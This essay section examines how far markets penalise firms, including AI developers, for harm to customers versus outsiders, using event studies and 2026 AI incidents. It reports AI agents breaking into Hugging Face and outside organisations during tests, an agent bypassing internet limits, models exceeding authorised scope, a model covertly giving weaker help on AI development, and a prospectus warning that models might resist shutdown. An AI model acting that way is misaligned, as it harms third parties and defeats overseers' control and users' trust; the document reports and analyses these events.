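Companies that deceive their own investors fare much worse. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 US enforcement actions for false accounts from 1978 to 2002. They also had to subtract the part of each fall in share price that only reversed the inflation caused by the false accounts. Suppose a company has assets of $100 and investors value it at one and a half times its assets, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, its value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the first $15 of the fall only returns the value to $150.

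On average, companies lost 38% of their market value over the announcements about their cases. Karpoff and colleagues attribute 24.5% of that loss to the correction, 8.8% to legal penalties and 66.6% to reputation. For a company worth $1 billion, that is roughly $93 million, $34 million and $253 million. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalty.

Some of this remainder may reflect other problems, since companies with false accounts often have them, and about a third of the firms filed for bankruptcy during the period studied. Karpoff and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the 194 firms that survived the whole process. Reputation made up 73% of their losses, which counts against the idea that the original figure mostly reflected news of impending failure. The figure does include some costs unrelated to the terms of trade, such as managers' time spent on the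 investigation and new internal controls. Even so, the contrast with pollution is very large and in the direction that the argument about terms of trade predicts.

### How much fourteen cases can show

The British result for outsiders rests on only 14 cases. The test statistics that Armour and colleagues report imply that the average gain of 0.43% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a reputational loss of about 1.8% of the firm's value to a gain of about 2.7%. For the £1 billion firm, the study could have missed a loss of up to about £18 million. The study is good evidence that harming outsiders costs a firm less than harming customers, but it doesn't establish that harming outsiders costs nothing.

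Armour and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put back most of the cases they had removed, making a sample of 80. Shares fell by 1.32% after harm to customers or investors and rose by 0.12% after harm to outsiders. The fall was statistically significant on only one of their two tests, as one would expect after adding cases whose news had leaked or coincided with something else.

The classification also involved judgment. A control failure in one of Toronto Dominion Bank's trading books counted as harm to customers or investors, while failures in how Nomura valued its books counted as harm to outsiders. The smaller group had 14 cases, so a few such decisions could change the average.

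Armour and colleagues also raise the possibility that investors who half suspected a firm of cheating its customers might be relieved to learn that the regulator had punished it for something else. The share price would then rise, which could hide a real penalty for harming outsiders. This would require investors to have been suspicious already, and the economists had dropped the cases in which the offence or the investigation was already public. They kept five that investors might have half expected. In three, the press had speculated about a malpractice common to the firm's whole industry. In another, the Royal Bank of Scotland fine, the earlier news concerned money laundering, not cheated customers. The reputational loss after harm to customers or investors remained when the economists left these cases out. Rumours may have circulated without reaching the newspapers, but it's hard to believe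 they were common enough to hide a penalty as large as the one that followed harm to customers.

A more serious limit is that the cases were mild. Half of the 14 concerned badly reported trades, for which it is hard to identify a particular victim, and fines were as low as £100,000 for firms the size of HSBC and UBS. None of the 14 resembled a disaster. *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, the economists' VoxEU column about their study, extends the finding to environmental crime, which their British sample did not include. The American evidence supports that extension for ordinary violations, but the typical case there was also modest. In the 1999 working paper on polluters, the average fine or damage award was $9.4 million, but the median was $600,000.

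The economists conclude in the column that penalties should be much greater for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers. This follows even if the true reputational loss from harming outsiders is somewhat above zero, because regulators would still have to make up most of the difference.

### When the market did punish harm to outsiders

Some harm to outsiders has cost firms a good deal without court action. Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky, in *The Value of Names*, a preprint dated October 2025, gathered reports of 354 incidents in 31 countries in which a total of 496 people involved in mining disputes were killed. The victims included Indigenous leaders, environmental campaigners and clergy, who would not normally have had dealings with the mine's owner. The economists linked a listed company to a killing if the reports named it or its mine. A link does not mean that the company had any part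 in the crime.

Ten trading days after a killing, the companies' shares had returned on average two percentage points less than market movements predicted, and the median company had lost more than $100 million in market value. None of the companies faced a legal penalty, so almost all of this counts as reputational loss. Shares in mining companies that operated near the killings but were not named in the reports did not fall significantly. The effect also disappeared when other big stories dominated the news. Hedge funds sold shares in the named companies, which signed 32% fewer new contracts with business partners and gained 39% fewer new corporate customers from North America and Europe.

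The finding contradicts the assumption that customers and investors act only on their own losses. It still fits the rest of the argument, because the company bore a cost when people who dealt with it changed their terms. Perhaps the buyers feared for their own reputations, or did not want to be associated with murder. Either way, they reacted to an unambiguous harm with a date and a victim, which the press tied to a company by name. Pollution spread over a river basin rarely has all of these features.

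The comparison with Britain depends on how many days are measured. The mining companies' shares hardly moved on the day of the killing, fell by about 0.7 points the next day, and fell most steeply between the fifth and tenth days. A three-day window like the one Armour and colleagues used would have missed most of the reaction. Longer windows include more unrelated news, so Kreitmeir and colleagues also compared the companies with other mining firms active in the same country, and they still found a fall.

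The killings continued anyway. Kreitmeir and colleagues found more of them where governments depended more heavily on mining royalties. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that those who gained locally from a mine had reasons to silence its opponents that a falling share price in Toronto or London did not affect. The killers may also have been paramilitaries or others the company did not control, in which case its losses would not have restrained them.

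Mirova also summarises a study of sudden spikes in negative social-media posts about companies' conduct. Shares fell by 0.29% more than expected on the day of a spike. The effect came from social and governance issues, while spikes about environmental harm had no significant overall effect. Social issues can involve customers and staff as well as outsiders, so the study is weak evidence either way.

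Share prices can fall sharply after pollution lawsuits. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* examines 55 suits against leading companies, chosen from 1,221 partly because the company's shares had fallen by 5% or more. Because of this selection, the 55 cases don't show how share prices respond to a typical suit. They also don't show whether investors feared anything beyond the damages.

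Kreitmeir and colleagues cite earlier research that found the market penalty after major environmental accidents was temporary. If that holds generally, a catastrophe would lower a company's market value for a while, and then leave the company with its legal bill. I would not rely heavily on this finding, because a catastrophe large enough to close a company could not appear as a temporary fall in its value.

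### Measuring the same loss at an AI developer

Most of these methods won't work on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A private developer such as OpenAI has no daily share price. Its funding rounds put a value on it, but they are months apart, and new models and changes in investors' enthusiasm move that value far more than most incidents would. A newly listed company has a daily price but too little price history. Armour and colleagues used 260 days of prices to estimate how each share normally moved, and Kreitmeir and colleagues left out shares that had traded on fewer than 200 of the 250 days before the event window.

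The largest listed developers have long price histories but are too big for the method. If a company is worth $2 trillion and its shares typically move 1% a day for unrelated reasons, those movements typically come to about 1.7%, or $35 billion, over three days. An AI incident that cost the company $5 billion would be too small to distinguish from them. A flat share price after an incident at such a company is therefore no evidence that customers didn't care.

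Researchers can still look for reputational loss in sales, prices, contract terms and borrowing costs. They need to make the same correction for what would have happened anyway, which matters a great deal in a market growing this fast. Suppose a developer's quarterly revenue was $5 billion before an incident and grows by 10% in the next quarter, while comparable developers grow by 15%. Its revenue has risen but is $250 million lower than expected. If 40 cents of each missing dollar would have been profit, the developer has lost $100 million in the quarter, or about $400 million if the gap lasts a year, before any fines.

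This estimate is much rougher than an event study. There are only a handful of comparable developers, and if the lost customers moved to them, their growth exaggerates the gap. There also aren't yet 40 similar incidents to average over, and a single developer's bad quarter could have many causes.

The percentages from banks and mining companies do not transfer to AI developers, but the reason they differ probably does. Karpoff and colleagues found that firms caught in accounting fraud lost more reputation when they relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that customers and suppliers trust but cannot enforce. Buyers of AI models depend heavily on such promises because they can check so little themselves, so a developer that broke them could expect its reputation to suffer.

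Markets are more likely to punish a firm for harming outsiders when the news changes what paying customers expect from their own use of the product. If a model helps a stranger write scam messages, it still works just as well for the accountants who subscribe to it. But if it breaks into a stranger's computers while carrying out an ordinary task, those accountants have reason to worry about what it might do on theirs.

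## AI risks that customers charge for: errors, data leaks and contract liability

Customers can make a developer pay for failures that affect their own work, because they bear the loss and control the payments. This applies to wrong answers, leaks of confidential data, and claims a customer has to settle because of something a model did. All three risks do fairly well on the five questions, though each has different gaps.

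| | Wrong answers | Leaked data | Claims against a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | The customer, who redoes the work or lives with the mistake | The customer and the people its files describe | The customer or the developer, depending on their contract |
| Do they trade with the developer? | Yes | Only the customer does | Yes |
| Can they see the risk beforehand? | Frequent errors, but not rare ones | Barely | They can read the clauses but not foresee the claims |
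| Can they leave or demand better terms? | Yes, at renewal or by sending work to a rival | Yes, before they hand anything over | Large customers can |
| What else brings the loss back? | Refunds and discounts | Privacy law | Courts |

### Errors cost the developer at renewal

Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for a model and spends $300,000 a year correcting its mistakes. A rival model costs the same but would need only $100,000 of corrections, so switching would save the company $200,000 a year. The current developer can fix the errors, offer a discount of that size or risk losing the account. But if switching takes $500,000 of new software work and the company plans only two years ahead, the move costs $250,000 a year, more than it saves. The company then stays even if the developer leaves the errors unfixed. If the company planned five years ahead, the move would cost only $100,000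 a year, and the company could credibly threaten to leave.

Business customers do move to better models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. On Vercel, a developer platform, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. One explanation is that customers send routine work to cheap models and pay more where mistakes are expensive.

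Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. The newsletter thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of three successive versions of Claude Opus and partly to a strong rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Price also mattered, as business customers were already threatening in June to switch to cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This evidence doesn't separate the effect of reliability from that of speed, ability or cost, but it does show that a developer's growth can slow within a quarter when its models disappoint customers.

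### Customers buy data protection through contract terms

A company that sends its contracts or source code to a model can't inspect the developer's servers, and it may never learn that someone copied its files. It has to rely on the developer's promises, and the best promise is to keep as little data as possible. If a law firm sends 1,000 confidential documents a day and the developer keeps them for 30 days, a break-in can expose 30,000 stored documents, compared with none if the developer keeps nothing.

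Developers compete on these promises. In its terms for American schools, Anthropic agrees that the customer keeps its rights to what it submits and owns what the model produces, and Anthropic promises not to train models on either. Eligible OpenAI customers can have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers, even with its most advanced models. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, OpenAI is also testing a system that would prevent the company from seeing this material while its own computers process it. Anthropic lets eligible organisations hold their own encryption keys and gives them logs of who has looked at their data.

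The people whose details appear in the files, such as a hospital's patients, have no contract with the developer. The hospital looks after their interests to some extent, because privacy law and its own reputation make a leak expensive for it. This is one of the few cases in which a market protects outsiders reasonably well, because a paying customer knows it will bear much of their loss.

### Who pays when a customer's clients claim

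An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal bill if a third party makes a claim against them. A *liability cap* is the most that one side of a contract can owe the other. Business software contracts often set the cap at about a year's fees.

Suppose a travel agency pays $1 million a year for a model, and bad advice from its chatbot costs the agency $5 million in compensation to travellers. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the agency recovers at most $1 million, so the share of the loss returned to the developer is at most 0.2. An uncapped indemnity for such claims would raise that share to 1. The developer would then charge more, but it would also save a dollar for every dollar of claims it prevented. That incentive is useful if the developer can fix the model more cheaply than each agency can work around the fault.

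Some developers have accepted a larger share of the liability. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. That is good evidence that buyers can demand protection, but an indemnity covers only what its wording includes, and the most heavily advertised ones concern copyright claims, not mistakes. An "unlimited" indemnity can therefore lift the liability cap for one kind of claim and leave it in place for everything else.

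### A model of one provider and several deployers

Tsoy's model, introduced earlier for its account of who pays the provider, works out how much safety this kind of bargaining buys. One provider sells access to a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies. Deployers bear all the costs of accidents, as lost reputation or fines. The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
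2. Each deployer negotiates its access fee with the provider separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much extra safety training to do on its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for consumers.

Tsoy writes a deployer's cost per unit sold as *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the deployer adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fit a travel agency's work less well than the agency's own data do. The number *b* sets the cost of accidents from a badly trained model, and β sets how quickly training reduces that cost.

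The deployer adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. That happens when

*k* + *n*^ρ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of an example and *A* is how much the deployer's profit falls when its cost per unit rises. The right-hand side doesn't contain *n*. If the provider does more, deployers do correspondingly less and the finished product is equally safe, unless the provider goes beyond this level on its own.

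Competition makes deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, but some of its new customers come from rivals, and the industry gains nothing when customers switch deployers. In Tsoy's equations, a cost saving is worth (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much to a deployer as to the whole industry, where *m* is the number of deployers and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With four deployers and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2, so for every $2 million a deployer gains from a safety measure, its rivals together lose $1 million. If β is 1, each deployer's product has about 41% more safety data behind it than would maximise the industry's total profit.

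This investment is excessive only from the industry's point of view. When consumers' gains from cheaper products count too, the deployers in this example invest about 6% too little, and would invest too much only if there were eight or more of them. This measure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Competition can also reduce safety spending, because each additional deployer leaves the others with smaller profits to protect.

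The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose another $1 million of safety training would save the four deployers $400,000 each on their own training, or $1.6 million in total. Under flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the provider would recover only half of that, $800,000, so it doesn't spend the extra $1 million. The deployers would gain by paying for the training jointly, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already paid for its training. Tsoy treats this as a collective-action problem and finds that a modest minimum standard for the provider's training can raise the industry's profit, while a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

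The provider's reluctance does not necessarily make products less safe, because in this example the deployers do the missing training themselves, so it is done four times. It affects safety only when products rely entirely on the provider's training. Even then, the provider may invest too little or too much, because deployers that compete on safety will pay higher fees for a safer model.

The model is little help in assessing risks to outsiders, because it counts only accidents that cost some deployer money. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as training data grow. Because it has a single provider and considers rivals only in an appendix, it almost entirely leaves out the threat to switch to a competing developer, which matters a lot to real customers.

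### The case for relying on markets

The best argument for markets begins with fear of AI failures, which holds back sales. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe large companies that want to use AI but can't measure or manage its risks, so anyone who reduces that uncertainty can expect to be paid for it. Their formula values an AI project at its expected return minus a penalty for risk, which is the variability of the return multiplied by the buyer's dislike of risk. For example, two tools might each earn a company $10 million on average, with standard deviations of $4 million and $8 million. If the company subtracts half the standard deviation, the tools are worth $8 million and $6 million to it, so it will pay up to $2 million more for the steadier one.

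They identify four ways in which markets can turn this preference into pressure:

- **Insurance** puts a price on risk, and insurers can refuse cover to careless clients or charge them more. When premiums rose for commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates.
- **Audits** let buyers compare developers without having to inspect each one. Because auditors' findings and certificates are usually public, a company has a reputation to protect.
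- **Procurement** lets buyers make safety a condition of sale. A government or large bank could insist on standards that smaller customers would never manage to negotiate.
- **Due diligence**, the checks investors make before they commit money, can steer capital away from developers with poorly controlled risks.

These mechanisms have an advantage over regulation because the people who apply them have money at stake and don't need to wait for a law. They could also help some outsiders, for example when an auditor checking a system for a customer finds a security hole that affects everybody. But Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society, and they note that the expected return in their formula leaves out externalities unless someone deliberately adds them. They also think that buyers underrate risk when enthusiasm for AI is high. Their argument is therefore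 strongest for the risks in this section, and it depends on standard disclosures that would let buyers compare developers.

Investors have limited power to enforce anything at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Other shareholders can sell their shares, which lowers the price, but they can't replace management. This arrangement might also help outsiders, since managers who don't fear a shareholder revolt can keep a safeguard that costs money.

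Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its models could be misused for weapons and cyberattacks, might resist being shut down, and could cause harm that leads to lawsuits (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. The filing does include harms to outsiders, but its purpose is to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares.

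### Customers whom the market protects badly

Buyers can't reward reliability they can't measure. If two models look alike in trials but one fails half as often in rare cases, customers will pay the same for both, and the developer that spent more on reliability earns no return on it. Customers may not even notice when a developer lowers quality on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation that the model would give less effective help with requests related to developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a huge outcry, after which Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

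Customers won that concession within days of the model's release, but they could complain only because Anthropic had published the policy. Otherwise, a customer who got a poor answer would have had no reason to suspect a deliberate limit and could not have told it from an ordinary failure. The case suggests that customer pressure works quickly on practices customers know about and hardly at all on hidden ones.

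Customers who depend on one supplier have a similar problem, since they may see a fault clearly but be unable to leave. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that Anthropic might buy software companies, build Claude into their products and block other models. Customers would then have to replace the whole product to change the model. Recent price cuts suggest that customers can still switch, since companies with captive customers rarely need to cut prices. OpenAI reduced prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Still, some customers have much more bargaining power than others. Two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), so either is better placed to demand changes than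 a firm paying $5,000 a month.

Individual users are the least protected, although they chose the product and many pay for it. The New Republic mentions chatbots that drew people into delusions or persuaded them to follow fatal medical advice. Users cannot test in advance how a chatbot will gradually affect their mental health, and a person whose judgment it has distorted is unlikely to cancel. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour are not yet fully understood, and that minors may be more susceptible to harmful content.

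The lost revenue is also too small to matter to the developer. If a thousand users suffer serious harm and all cancel a $20-a-month subscription, the developer loses $240,000 a year. It loses no subscription revenue when free users leave. Consumers have one source of commercial influence: Anthropic relies on people who like Claude at home to recommend it at work, so it could lose business accounts if it gained a reputation for harming users. Otherwise, consumers depend on courts and regulators for protection, much as outsiders do.

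### Customers against a safeguard for outsiders

Market pressure can also work against outsiders, as it did after Anthropic introduced a data retention rule in June 2026. The company would keep all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, for at least 30 days to detect people who used the models for new kinds of cyberattack. It said it would not train on the data. Anthropic applied the rule even to customers entitled to zero retention, though they could keep that protection if they stayed with older models.

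The victims of a cyberattack are mostly strangers to Anthropic. Almost none of the customers whose data it would store were attackers, yet they lost confidentiality. In a risk report, Anthropic predicted that the storage rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors did not follow. Some customers complained publicly. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), published on a small news site, claims that the day after Fable 5's release, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, but a claim from one minor source deserves little weight.

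In August OpenAI began to offer zero data retention for its advanced models, so businesses unhappy with Anthropic's data retention requirement could get better terms from a competitor. Within a month, Anthropic announced an alternative to the requirement (Engadget, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to businesses that found it hard to use the models with sensitive information.

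Anthropic began introducing the new system on 23 November 2026, after developing it with more than 100 customers. As Metz describes it, customers still have to keep the material for 30 days, but they can store it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the material from time to time for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer gets the details and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert but can't read the material.

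It is uncertain how much the old rule cost Anthropic. Thezvi lists it among the reasons for the slower third quarter and notes that Anthropic discusses the issue on page 49 of the prospectus, among the risks to its business. But the weaker models and the competition from OpenAI came at the same time, and some customers who avoided Fable probably used another Claude model instead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so they evidently did not leave in large numbers. The share price can't settle the question, because trading began only four days before the new system appeared.

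Losing even a small share of its customers can cost a developer more than it saves by protecting outsiders. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so losing 1% of sales would have cost it $168 million in revenue in three months. In the invented misuse case above, a safeguard that prevented $500 million of expected harm saved the developer only $10 million.

Customers had a legitimate complaint, since every stored file can leak, and their pressure led Anthropic to a less intrusive design that keeps some of the protection. The new system looks weaker against an attacker who is the customer, or who controls the customer's account, because the attacker then holds the evidence and receives the warning. Anthropic can still act on its own alert, but with less evidence. Customers could bargain over who would hold the data, and more than 100 of them helped design the replacement. The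 people the original rule was meant to protect from cyberattacks had no comparable way to take part.

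## AI risks that fall on outsiders: misuse and loss of control

Anthropic's storage rule dealt with one form of misuse, cyberattacks. Misuse does most of its damage to outsiders, and so does loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting outside what its developer or user authorised.

### Misuse, from one fraud to an epidemic

In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud against a company that later identified itself as Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee joined a video call on which all the other participants were AI-generated deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million, or $25 million. Arup had no contract with the maker of the software, so it could not take its business elsewhere, and it could not have known which tool the criminals would choose.

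Suppose the criminals had paid $50 a month for that software. If the developer closed their account after the fraud, it would lose $600 a year, roughly 0.002% of what Arup lost. Only a court or a regulator could make the developer bear more of the loss, and Arup would first have to find out which of many similar tools the criminals had used. Arup and other companies can tighten their payment checks, which makes the next fraud harder but costs the developer nothing.

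Larger attacks can also hit a developer's own customers. Anthropic's prospectus, as summarised by NDTV Profit, describes a case from September 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 targets around the world and got into a few of them. Some targets of such a campaign may well be Claude customers, but a company that cancels its Claude subscription remains just as exposed to hackers who use Claude. A depositor can escape a weak bank's losses by withdrawing their money, whereas leaving an AI developer over misuse protects nobody unless enough customers leave to make the developer change its safeguards, and each customer would rather have the others bear the burden of leaving.

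Biological misuse is the extreme case. According to Mint, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. If such an attempt succeeded and a disease spread, the victims would include customers, lenders, shareholders and staff of every AI company. None of them could have lowered their risk by dealing with a different developer. They might also never learn which model the attacker had used, because the developer holds the conversation records.

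### What the attack on Hugging Face cost

The clearest case of loss of control so far came on 11 July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity exercise broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. The agents were looking for the exercise's solution, which they did not find. No customer had asked for the attack, and Hugging Face had no part in the exercise.

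Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the consequences but does not estimate their financial cost. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials for its services. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired outside investigators and informed the police. It found no tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the attack had exposed customer or partner data. It also advised its users to change their access tokens and review recent activity, so some of the burden fell on people one step further removed from OpenAI.

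Other developers' safeguards also hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face's engineers sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face wrote that this was no argument against safety measures, but filters meant to protect outsiders had blocked a victim during an emergency, and the victim turned to a model it could run without them.

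Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it when it published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI then said that two of its models were responsible. The admission tied the attack to a specific developer, a link that victims of AI harm often cannot prove. It also exposed OpenAI to claims, and developers have less reason to admit responsibility if they expect doing so to be expensive.

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that one model had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Customers could hardly have demanded lower prices to offset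 these risks beforehand, since Anthropic disclosed the first breaches only after a rival's accident had prompted it to check.

### What Hugging Face asked for, and what it got

On 28 July, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build better defences, and for the complete record of what the agents had done. Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue asked for these in place of damages. By late July OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither.

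Delangue told CNN that he would not sue because Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the means nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers. He also thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation. Asked about the computing power, he said only that there were "good talks", according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, a Russian account of the interview. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI earns $100 million in about 18 hours.

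Hugging Face did obtain some of the information. OpenAI disclosed a log in which one agent had recorded its progress, and in August it published a technical report on the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. These disclosures gave the public a fuller account than victims of hacking usually get, though not a complete one.

Hugging Face also gained from the publicity. Delangue met lawmakers and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and led a march in San Francisco in support of open models. The Indian Express reports that the volume of data uploaded to Hugging Face's library rose by 58% in the two weeks after the attack. The figure comes from a chart Delangue posted, and a few very large models could account for much of the increase. In September Nvidia, the chip company, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Investors had valued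 it at $4.5 billion in 2023, and in 2025 it turned down an investment at a $7 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026).

None of these gains cost OpenAI anything, so they did not raise the share of the loss that OpenAI bore. They also depended on Hugging Face having a product that the attack helped to advertise, a chief executive with a large audience, and allies such as Nvidia. A hospital or water company with the same losses would have had far less to bargain with. Even with these advantages, Hugging Face was relying on OpenAI's goodwill for any payment.

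Some security researchers blamed a badly isolated test environment, and Jacobs points out that a simple operating error would weaken the case for an industry-wide response. The cause matters to researchers who want to prevent the next attack, but it doesn't change Hugging Face's losses.

### OpenAI's revenue after the attack

OpenAI's sales rose after July, but the size of the increase depends on the accounting. Press reports based on unnamed sources put its annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by 12, above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September. On 8 October, Mills (2026) corrected the later figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

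Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) traces most of the gap between the two figures to an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a source who told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Reportedly Trails Prior Expectations By $20B*, the August figure may also have been adjusted, so the rise from $40 billion to $50 billion may compare figures calculated differently. The $6.7 billion that OpenAI reported for the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year, is a safer starting point. By September, its sales were running at nearly twice that rate.

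This growth does not prove customers were indifferent to the attack, because nobody knows what sales would have been without it. OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September, and either could have offset the loss of some worried customers. Suppose revenue would otherwise have reached $52 billion. The attack would then have cost OpenAI $2 billion a year in sales, or $800 million in profit at the earlier rate of 40 cents per dollar. That lost profit is eight times what Hugging Face asked for, but the lost sales would not be noticeable in a revenue figure that varies by $20 billion depending on how it is counted.

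Customers also had limited reason to think the attack concerned them. The models were running in a test with reduced safety restrictions, and one of them was not yet on sale. A company that uses OpenAI's software to sort invoices could reasonably expect its own version to behave differently. The revenue figures make it unlikely that the attack caused a mass departure, but they do not show why customers stayed. Customers may not have cared, may have cared but had no better supplier, or may have judged that their own risk had not changed.

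### Who made OpenAI slow down

OpenAI changed its behaviour after the attack, in ways that probably cost it more than $100 million. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training more broadly, along with other work in which its most capable models used tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes this pause to an agent that had bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1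 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Response | What led to it | Did customers or investors have a stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Little, since the work was internal |
| Broader pause, September | New incidents in training and testing | Little directly, though governments were among those affected |
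| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Results of internal tests | Yes, customers would have used the model |
| No share sale in 2026 | Safety work, according to Altman | Yes, investors would have bought the shares |

OpenAI's managers made these decisions, and the reports attribute them to the agents' behavior rather than to lost sales. Politicians were also watching, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. Of these decisions, the shelved release is the easiest to explain by market pressure, because a customer who gives an agent access to its systems has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions, and in this case concern for customers also protected outsiders.

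Altman told *Fortune* that this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public and that he was happy to deal with safety as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He later said that Wall Street investors' short-term expectations could clash with slowdowns for safety, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*. If he is right, shareholders would have pushed against the restraint that outsiders needed. There were also ordinary reasons to wait, such as the volatile markets and high interest rates blamed by a finance professor quoted in Taube's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*. Altman's explanation makes OpenAI look good, so it shouldn't count as proof that safety was the deciding reason.

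### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic went ahead with its sale, so investors had to decide what to pay for a company that warned of disasters. Its October 2026 prospectus devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in that of SpaceX, which owns a rival developer. Anthropic wrote that without enough safeguards, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to test and safeguard them.

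Anthropic wrote these warnings for shareholders, so those about runaway development and misuse end with harm to the company, such as lower revenue, lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology's abilities could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue with potential consequences for society.

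thezvi reads the document as an attempt to sound like a normal company. On that reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and understates both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also ties its business to having AI systems help build their successors, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors therefore learned about the danger from the same document that told them how much the company would lose by holding back.

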